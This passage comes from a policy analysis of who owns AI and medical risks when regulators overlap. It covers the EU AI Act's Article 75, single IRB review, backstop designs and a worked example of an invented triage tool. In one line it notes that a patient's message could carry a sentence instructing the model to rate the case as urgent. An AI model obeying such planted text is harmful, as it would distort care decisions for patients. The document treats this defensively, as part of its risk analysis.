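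The AI Office can enter business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and impose fines. It can charge penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. The amended Act requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the money isn't guaranteed.

The office is also responsible for any outside assessment that a high-risk system in its charge needs before sale. The Commission must assign this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the work from a body that performs badly. The office therefore remains responsible while others do the testing, much like a lead auditor. The provider pays the notified body directly, which leaves the usual concern that an examiner depends on the firm for its fees.

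### The right to an answer

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can send the AI Office a formal request under Article 75(2a). The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. Within four months, the office must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it takes the case, it must also report major developments and the outcome.

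Under the EU procedure, an authority that made a request would learn within four months whether anyone was acting, which would directly correct a false belief about what another body was doing. BaFin couldn't hold FREP to any such deadline in the Wirecard case.

The procedure only helps an authority that already has strong grounds for suspicion. An authority with weaker grounds can send an ordinary request under Article 75a, but that provision sets no deadline for a reply. The new provisions also do not let the national authority act on its own while it waits, or take over if the answer is late or unconvincing.

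Incident reports follow a similar route. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to the office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Article 75 doesn't mention passing it to the authority in the country where the harm occurred, although that authority may be supervising the company that was using the system.

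Article 75 is much clearer about which body has sole power than about what that body must know. The office must publish its enforcement decisions, but it won't make any about a system it never examines. The high-risk duties haven't taken effect, so there is little experience yet of how the arrangement works.

### One ethics board for many hospitals

American medicine has tried single ownership for longer. An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that checks that the risks of research on people are as low as possible and that participants know enough to consent. For decades, every hospital in a large trial could have its own board review the same plan.

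Having many boards review one study cost time and money, and it may also have been unsafe. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* recounts Jerry Menikoff's 2010 argument that this practice diffuses responsibility and may expose participants to undue risks. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* also cites research suggesting that duplicate reviews can make a study less likely to meet ethical standards.

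NIH's rule requiring a single institutional review board for most of its multi-site studies took effect in January 2018, and a similar rule for most other federally funded research followed in 2020. FDA proposed its own version in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). That proposal was still a "potential rulemaking" in July 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), so many trials that drug companies pay for still do not have to use a single board.

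Hospitals that accept a single review board's decision seem to start studies sooner. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports on 13 hospitals that accepted such a decision in a trial of flu vaccines.

| | Hospitals using the single board | Hospital using its own board | Published averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to approval | 81 | 121 | 103 |
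| Days to first participant | 126 | 149 | 169 |

The comparison is weak because only one hospital used its own board, and the costs were higher than the estimates for local review. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up* covers nine large heart trials. The more recent trials used central boards more often and got approval faster, but they also differed in other ways. The median hospital in the whole sample still needed 255 days to get started.

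Setting up the first agreement can take a long time. In a trial described in *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the shared board's approval took 11 months at the first hospital, then about one month at each later one. This favours trials with many sites. Experience may also help. In the survey in *Perspectives of Researchers and Research Team Members Regarding Their Experience with sIRBs*, 53 percent of people who had used a single board for more than ten studies found it more cost-effective than separate boards, compared with 41 percent of those with less experience. More than 84 percent of respondents agreed that NIH's multi-site trials benefit from a single board.

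### Why hospitals still review the study

*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) found that most hospitals still conduct some kind of internal review. Under the Common Rule, a hospital remains responsible for the research on its premises and for the welfare of the participants. The reform thus gave one board the power to approve a study but left every hospital with part of the duty to know about the research it hosts.

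Some internal review is sensible because a hospital has to find out whether its staff are competent to run the study and whether its pharmacy can handle the drug. But some hospitals repeat the whole ethics assessment, which defeats the purpose. This evidence comes from a half-day workshop with 63 invited participants, so it is more useful for explaining why hospitals do this than for measuring how often.

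The new arrangement also divides responsibility, because the single board needs information from each hospital about state laws, local medical practice and the people likely to enrol. Green and colleagues warn that boards may fail to ask for this information and hospitals may fail to send it. A board might then approve a study that breaks a state's law, or accept a treatment as standard care when one hospital doesn't normally use it. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* reports that it remains unclear what local information a board should consider. The board and a hospital could easily each assume that the other has dealt with an issue that neither has raised.

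The board's powers are also limited. It can act on a study, but only the hospital has authority over the researcher. If a researcher breaks the rules, the hospital may have to respond to another institution's findings without having seen all the evidence.

Whether the reform worked is still debated. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, disputes Min-Fu Tsan's claim that it ended the delays caused by multiple boards, and cites later studies in which the burden persisted or grew. Pearce wants dying patients to have far more say over trials, so he has reason to stress delay, but he is right that issuing a rule doesn't prove it worked.

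Central review has been more orderly at StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials whose central board is in Cincinnati. *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes written procedures that divide the work between the board, the researchers and the hospitals. For example, the board and the hospital jointly manage the conflicts of interest of each site's lead researcher. The hospital manages those of its other researchers and reports them to the board.

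These agreements need maintenance. The first hospitals signed in a median of 27 days in 2014, but renewals a decade later took more than 100 days on average, partly because many of the listed contacts were out of date. StrokeNet also added an independent board in 2020 to expand its capacity, and can use it if the Cincinnati board can't review a study in time. (Most of the people who wrote this account work at the university that runs the central board.)

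These figures don't measure whether participants are safer. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report from Congress's audit office, found that the two federal agencies overseeing the boards had never assessed how well the boards protect participants, partly because no validated measures exist. Menikoff's warning about diffuse responsibility is therefore untested, as is the worry that a single board will miss problems that several would have caught.

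GAO also found that reviews were becoming concentrated. Independent boards, which don't belong to the institutions doing the research, reviewed 25 percent of certain drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of these boards. FDA later reported that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

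### Other ways to divide the work

Centralising authority and removing overlap are separate choices, though reformers who dislike overlap often propose a merger. In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman (2013) distinguish three choices: whether to centralise authority, whether to let it overlap, and whether to make the bodies coordinate. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies to remove overlap. The new department would have had one division for small businesses and another for statistics, and both might have claimed responsibility for statistics about small businesses.

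Camacho and Glicksman add that the best arrangement may differ by function, such as monitoring, setting standards or enforcement. A law could therefore let several bodies monitor an AI system but allow only one to impose penalties. Companies would avoid conflicting orders, and more than one body could notice a problem.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that AI depends on markets the United States never properly regulated, such as cloud computing, data brokers and app stores, and that patching old laws makes the problem worse. An agency with this remit could look at risks that arise between a model and the services around it. But disputes about responsibility might simply move inside the agency,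 as Freeman and Rossi warned about merging agencies. If existing regulators kept their powers, the new agency would also add to the overlap.

*Coordinated shared authority.* Agencies can also keep their powers and agree to consult each other. This is cheaper than a reorganisation, and a second agency still checks the risk. Under the Common Rule, 20 departments and agencies adopted the same basic text. The National Academies still found that they define terms such as "clinical trial" differently, and proposed a coordinating body with authority over them. Without such a body, agencies can meet regularly, as FREP and BaFin did, and still misunderstand each other.

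*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) argues that separate authority led bank regulators into a race to the bottom, in which they became more lenient as banks chose among them. A bank gains from choosing a lenient regulator only if the strict ones then have no power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis, many lawmakers and experts blamed the race on overlap, and Congress required regulators to coordinate. According to the paper, more overlap might have been a better remedy.

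Suppose three regulators miss 10, 20 and 40 percent of a bank's dangerous practices. If the bank can choose one as its exclusive regulator, it can pick the one that misses 40 percent. If all three can examine it, together they will miss no more than 10 percent, provided the most careful one doesn't start relying on the others. This argument supports overlap only where firms can choose their overseer. Overlap could also subject banks to conflicting instructions.

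### One owner with a backstop

A backstop keeps some of the benefit of overlap without giving two bodies the same duty. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe one example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an American industry body that oversees securities brokers and enforces federal law. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its work. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it has a public agency and decades of legislation behind it. The campaign group Better Markets, which they quote, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that backing.

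A second body held in reserve needs its own evidence about the risk owner's work and a fixed occasion to review it. FDA was in reserve over NECC, and BaFin over Wirecard, and neither knew enough about the first body's work to judge when to step in.

The backstop doesn't have to repeat all of the owner's work. If an owner has stopped checking and one in ten of its files contains an obvious fault, a random sample of 20 files has an 88 percent chance of including at least one faulty file (1 − 0.9²⁰). The backstop's duty should be to know whether the owner is doing its job, which is a different question from the one the owner answers.

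A fairly small change could give Article 75 a backstop. If the AI Office failed to answer a formal request within four months, the national authority could gain the power to restrict the system temporarily in its own country. Companies would object to the risk of different orders from 27 countries, but that risk would arise only if the office missed its deadline, and the office could end it by replying.

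## Assigning owners for one medical AI system: a worked example

Suppose a company sells a tool that helps emergency departments in the EU decide which patients to see first. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms and measurements, and the tool suggests one of five levels of urgency, which the nurse can accept or change. The company wrote the tool's instructions and added medical reference material, but it didn't train the AI model. The tool sends each entry to a general-purpose model that another company runs on its own servers. The laws in this example are real, but the tool, the companies and all the figures about them are imaginary.

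Seven bodies have some responsibility for the tool. The developer trained the model. The manufacturer sells the tool and is its provider under the AI Act. A notified body assesses it before sale, and a national authority polices medical devices on the market. The AI Office supervises the developer, a data protection authority supervises the use of patients' information, and the hospital is the deployer.

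Guidance from the MDCG treats most AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk under the AI Act. Emergency triage is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. A tool that qualifies both ways goes through the device assessment. But the high-risk duties start eight months later for products than for listed uses, and it is unclear which date applies to a tool that is both. The tool in this example is therefore assumed to go on sale in September 2028, after both dates.

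### Who has to check what

The table applies the AI Act as amended by the July 2026 changes, which *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) marks up in the full text. "Checks" means the law requires a body to examine the risk itself. "Relies" means the body mainly acts on what another body tells it, and "silent" means no provision specifically directs it to the risk. Numbers refer to articles of the AI Act unless the cell names the GDPR. The model is assumed to be among the most capable, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk" and regulates more strictly.

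| Risk | Developer | Manufacturer | Notified body | National authority | AI Office | Data protection authority | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice for an under-represented group | Silent | Checks 10(2) | Checks 43(3) | Relies 20(2) | Silent | Relies 77(1) | Relies 27(1) |
| Attack that alters the advice | Checks 55(1) | Checks 15(5) | Checks 43(3) | Relies 20(2) | Relies 91(1) | Relies GDPR 33 | Relies 26(1) |
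| Model changes after approval | Silent | Relies 25(4) | Relies 43(4) | Relies 20(2) | Silent | Silent | Relies 13(3) |
| Staff stop questioning the tool | Silent | Relies 14(3) | Relies 14(3) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Relies 26(5) |
| Model flaw that shows only in triage | Silent | Checks 9(6) | Checks 43(3) | Relies 75(3) | Silent | Silent | Relies 26(5) |
| Patients' data leak | Checks GDPR 32 | Checks GDPR 32 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Relies GDPR 33 | Checks 26(9) |
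| Developer's servers fail | Silent | Checks 15(4) | Checks 43(3) | Relies 20(2) | Silent | Silent | Relies 26(1) |
| Hospital uses an adults-only tool on children | Silent | Checks 9(2) | Checks 43(3) | Relies 26(5) | Silent | Silent | Checks 26(1) |

Some of these marks are matters of judgment. A notified body works mostly from the manufacturer's file, but it has to judge the evidence and can refuse a certificate, so it counts as checking. The table leaves out the manufacturer's general duty under device law to control all of its product's risks, because including it would put "checks" in every row of the manufacturer's column without showing what the manufacturer has to look for. The Commission could limit some of these duties for devices under Article 2(13).

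A row with two checks can still leave part of a risk uncovered. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to examine its data for bias, but the developer holds the data used to train the underlying model, and Article 10 doesn't apply to the developer. If the model performs poorly on notes from patients who don't know the local language well, the manufacturer can find out only by testing the finished tool on such notes. The hospital must assess which groups the tool might harm before first using it, but it relies on the manufacturer's information to do so.

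Reports of harm may also go to different authorities. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits incident reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under device law. If the tool repeatedly underrates the urgency of cases in one group of patients and one of them dies, the manufacturer may have to send two reports. The country can choose which authority receives the report on discrimination, so the two reports might go to different offices, each with only part of the information.

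### Two rows where nobody checks

When the model changes, the hospital and the notified body depend on the manufacturer, which depends on the developer. The developer must keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on its model, but that duty doesn't require it to find out how a new version affects triage. It doesn't have to give advance notice either.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its purpose. Someone therefore has to test the changed tool to find out whether it needs another assessment. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) notes that the guidance also deals with changes that manufacturers plan in advance. That helps with the manufacturer's own updates, but the manufacturer can't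 plan for updates that the developer hasn't told it about.

Under Article 25, any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role. Read literally, this could make a developer that changes its model the provider of a triage tool it doesn't know about. The developer would reply that it changed its own model, not the tool. The manufacturer might disagree, since it would prefer not to be the provider.

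Changing the model may determine whether the high-risk duties apply. Under Regulation 2026/1744, tools already on sale when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that launched a tool shortly before the duties started would therefore have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

The other unchecked risk is that nurses stop questioning the tool. The manufacturer must design it so that nurses can stay aware of automation bias, and the notified body checks the design. The manufacturer can leave some safeguards to the hospital, and Article 9(3) limits the manufacturer's risk management to risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. The hospital must appoint competent people and monitor the tool according to the manufacturer's instructions. No provision specifically requires anyone to measure whether nurses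 still disagree with the tool when it is wrong, so a hospital could follow its instructions without finding out, although a conscientious one would probably check.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act help?

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the tool because Article 2(2)(a) excludes every product that falls under the Medical Device Regulation (European Union, 2024). Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that device law already imposes IT security requirements throughout a product's life. In its example, the Act covers a wellness tracker but not a certified medical device.

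The manufacturer therefore has to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement directly, including the part on inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. For this tool, such an input might be a sentence in a patient's message that instructs the model to rate the case as urgent.

The exclusion doesn't cover the ordinary tablet on which the nurse reads the advice. According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, the law applies in full from 11 December 2027. A hospital manager who sees the tablet's declaration of conformity might think it covers the medical software too.

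### A flaw that shows only in triage

Suppose the model gives too little weight to numbers near the end of a long text. People who use it as a chatbot hardly notice. But in the emergency department, nurses add each new blood pressure reading at the bottom of a patient's note, so the tool sometimes misses that a patient is getting worse.

The manufacturer has to test the tool for its intended purpose, and testing it on long, messy notes would probably expose the flaw. But the manufacturer may have used only short, tidy notes, and a notified body that reads only those results will miss the flaw too.

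Now suppose a patient dies in the waiting room. Under device law, the manufacturer reports the death to the national authority, which normally also enforces the AI Act for devices (Article 74(3)). That authority can restrict the tool or take it off the market, but it can't order the developer to repair the model. Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (Article 88).

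The AI Office can demand documents from the developer. Under Article 92, it can also test the model, but only to investigate systemic risks at EU level or, if the documents are insufficient, to check whether the developer has met its obligations. The developer may have met all its obligations, and a fault that endangers some patients in emergency departments may not amount to a systemic risk.

Both regulators could therefore act correctly and still leave the flaw in place. The national authority would restrict one tool and the AI Office would find no breach, while the same model might remain in a dozen other medical devices.

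The Act does provide one route across this boundary. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75(3). The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, although it probably knows less about triage than the authority that asked. Under Article 88(2), the authority can also ask the Commission to use its other powers over the model, but that provision sets no deadline.

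The AI Office is best placed to notice that several devices share a faulty model, but it may not receive the reports. Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident". Since the manufacturer reports deaths under device law, an official could easily conclude that this duty doesn't cover these deaths, and one death in each of five countries would then look like five separate problems.

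Apart from systems in very large online platforms and search engines, the AI Office has exclusive power only over systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the model. This manufacturer would therefore fall outside that power even without Article 75's exception, which leaves AI in regulated products with national authorities. The exception matters when a model developer sells its own triage tool, because without it the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. Legislators chose to keep the device authorities' medical knowledge, which is reasonable, but it means the two regulators have to ask each other questions.

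### Three owners

The manufacturer should own the risk that the model changes. The developer will know about a change first, but it can't tell what triage requires, and neither the hospital nor the notified body can see which version is running. The manufacturer can rerun its tests and suspend the tool. It also has some leverage, because Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with the supplier of its model, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement must specify the information the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act, so notice of new versions would fit there.

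The hospital should own the risk that nurses stop questioning the tool, since only the hospital can watch them work and change their training or shifts. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a regulated organisation must use training and its own processes to stop staff from rubber-stamping an AI's suggestions. However, a crowded hospital gains when nurses accept advice quickly, so it needs a measure of this risk that it can't easily misread.

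If nurses change few of the tool's suggestions, the tool could be good or the nurses could be inattentive, so the hospital can't rely on that figure alone. Suppose the tool is wrong for 5 percent of patients and the nurses change 1 percent of its suggestions. Even if every change is correct, four-fifths of the errors get through. The hospital can learn more by having nurses rate one patient in fifty before they see the tool's suggestion. If their ratings often differ from the tool's suggestions when they can't see them but almost never when they can, the nurses are probably deferring to the tool. To interpret the result, the hospital needs the manufacturer's estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

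The model flaw is the hardest of the three to assign. The AI Office can look for the flaw across products, but it can't take this tool off the market or easily judge a delay in treatment. The manufacturer must still test the tool, but it has a commercial reason to call a death an isolated case. The best owner is the national authority in the manufacturer's country, because it can protect patients without waiting for an answer about the model. It would also need to keep other countries' authorities informed.

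Each owner then needs a hand-off for the part of the question that it can't answer alone.

| | Model changes | Staff stop questioning the tool | Model flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| From and to | Manufacturer to developer | Hospital to manufacturer | National authority to AI Office |
| Question | What will differ from the version we tested, and when? | How often is the tool wrong about patients like ours? | Does this version overlook late numbers in long notes, and which other medical devices use it? |
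| Evidence sent | Version number; 500 made-up notes and the tool's ratings | Patient totals by age and complaint; results of the blind ratings | 40 made-up notes that trigger the fault; failure rate by length |
| Reply due | 30 days before a change; same day for an urgent security repair | 30 days | 30 days |
| Answer expires | With the next version, or after six months | With the next version, or after a year | With the next version, or after six months |
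| If refused | Manufacturer keeps the tested version or suspends the tool | Hospital has nurses rate every patient before seeing the suggestion | Authority restricts the tool to short notes |

A missed deadline counts as a refusal. In every case the owner keeps the risk and must take action that works without the other body's help. Otherwise the hand-off could also leave the question unresolved, as when FDA recommended action to Massachusetts and didn't check whether the response was enough.

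The expiry dates are there because an answer about one version of a model may be wrong about the next. They also force someone to confirm that the people named in the agreement still work there.

Some of these terms go beyond current law. Article 75(3) covers information for deciding whether this tool complies with the Act, but it doesn't clearly entitle the national authority to a list of other devices that use the model. The two regulators would need a separate agreement for that, and companies might object that their choice of supplier is confidential. The developer may also resist promising 30 days' notice to thousands of customers. It could instead keep the old version available for another month, which would give the manufacturer the same time for testing.

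### When a backstop is worth its cost

The manufacturer could still miss a fault after a model change. Suppose the notified body offers to test every new version as well. These invented figures show when that would be worth paying for:

- The developer releases four versions a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious triage fault. That makes 0.2 faults a year.
- The manufacturer's tests miss 20 percent of them, so 0.04 a year get through, or one every 25 years.
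- Each fault that reaches patients does €10 million of harm.
- The notified body charges €30,000 per version, or €120,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Faults reaching patients per year | Expected harm | Cost of backstop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 0.040 | €400,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| Backstop writes its own test notes and misses 30% of what remains | 0.012 | €120,000 | €120,000 | €240,000 |
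| Backstop reuses the manufacturer's notes and misses 80% of what remains | 0.032 | €320,000 | €120,000 | €440,000 |
| Backstop writes its own notes, but the manufacturer relaxes and misses 50% | 0.030 | €300,000 | €120,000 | €420,000 |

With these figures, the backstop pays for itself if it catches more than 30 percent of the faults the manufacturer misses (€120,000 ÷ €400,000) and the manufacturer stays as careful as before. If the manufacturer becomes less careful, the second test still prevents some harm, but not enough to justify its price. Reusing the manufacturer's notes takes less effort but misses too many faults.

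The notified body could instead test two of the four versions, chosen at random after the manufacturer has finished its own tests. That would cost €60,000, and the expected harm would be €260,000, for a total of €320,000. This is worse than testing every version when the manufacturer is careful, but better than testing every version when the manufacturer has become less careful. Because the manufacturer doesn't know which versions will be tested again, it can't rely on a second test.

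The answer depends on the monetary value placed on the harm from each fault. At €3 million, even the best backstop in the table would cost more than it saved, while at €50 million every version would be worth having. Much of this harm is injury and death, so a health service might reasonably pay for a second test that doesn't break even.

### Planting a fault

The bodies involved can test whether the owners and hand-offs work before something goes wrong by deliberately putting a fault into a copy of the tool and seeing who responds. The copy should handle only simulated patients.

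A small team plans the test, and at least one person on it comes from outside the seven bodies. It writes down the fault, the start time and the expected response in a sealed record. For example, it might connect the copy to a version of the model that ignores the last blood pressure reading. Nurses then use the copy in a training session with made-up patients, some of whom are getting worse. They know that the hospital runs such tests during the year, but not which sessions contain a fault. The team records when each of these steps happens:

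1. Someone notices that the advice is wrong.
2. That person tells the owner of the risk.
3. The owner sends the question and evidence to the next body.
4. That body answers, or the deadline passes.
5. Someone with the power to do so restricts the copy.

The team stops the session if anyone is about to act on the false advice for a real patient. When the session ends, the team tells everyone involved about the fault so that nobody investigates a danger that doesn't exist.

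Some tests can start with someone other than a nurse. The team could send the manufacturer a notice of a new model version on a Friday evening, through the channel the developer would use, and see when somebody opens it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in an inbox for nearly 36 hours. Starting tests at different points also shows whether a later step works when the earlier ones have failed.

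The regulatory sandboxes under Article 57 of the AI Act are a possible place for a first attempt. These are supervised programmes for testing AI before sale, and every EU country must have access to one by 2 August 2027. Data protection authorities take part when a system uses personal data. But companies in a sandbox know that officials are watching, so a good result there is weak evidence of what will happen in everyday use.

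One successful test proves little. If the chain of responses fails 30 percent of the time, it will still pass three tests in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). It would pass ten in a row only about 3 percent of the time, but at one test every three months, ten tests would take two and a half years, and changes in staff or software might make the early results out of date.

A planted fault can also provide evidence that investigators rarely have after a real disaster. Before announcing the results, the team should ask each body separately who it thought was dealing with the fault. If the national authority and the AI Office name each other, the test has revealed assumed coverage, provided that each was able to act and held back because it thought the other was dealing with the fault.

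The team should also compare what people do, because people don't always know why they held back, as the students in Darley and Latané's experiment showed. Before a randomly chosen half of the tests, the team could tell the manufacturer that the notified body will also test the new version, and make sure that it does. If the manufacturer misses more faults in those tests than in the others, it is relying on the second check.

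To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the manufacturer's miss rate from 20 to 50 percent, the team would need about 40 planted faults in each half of the comparison. One manufacturer could hardly run that many tests, but several could pool their results if they planted similar faults and recorded them in the same way.
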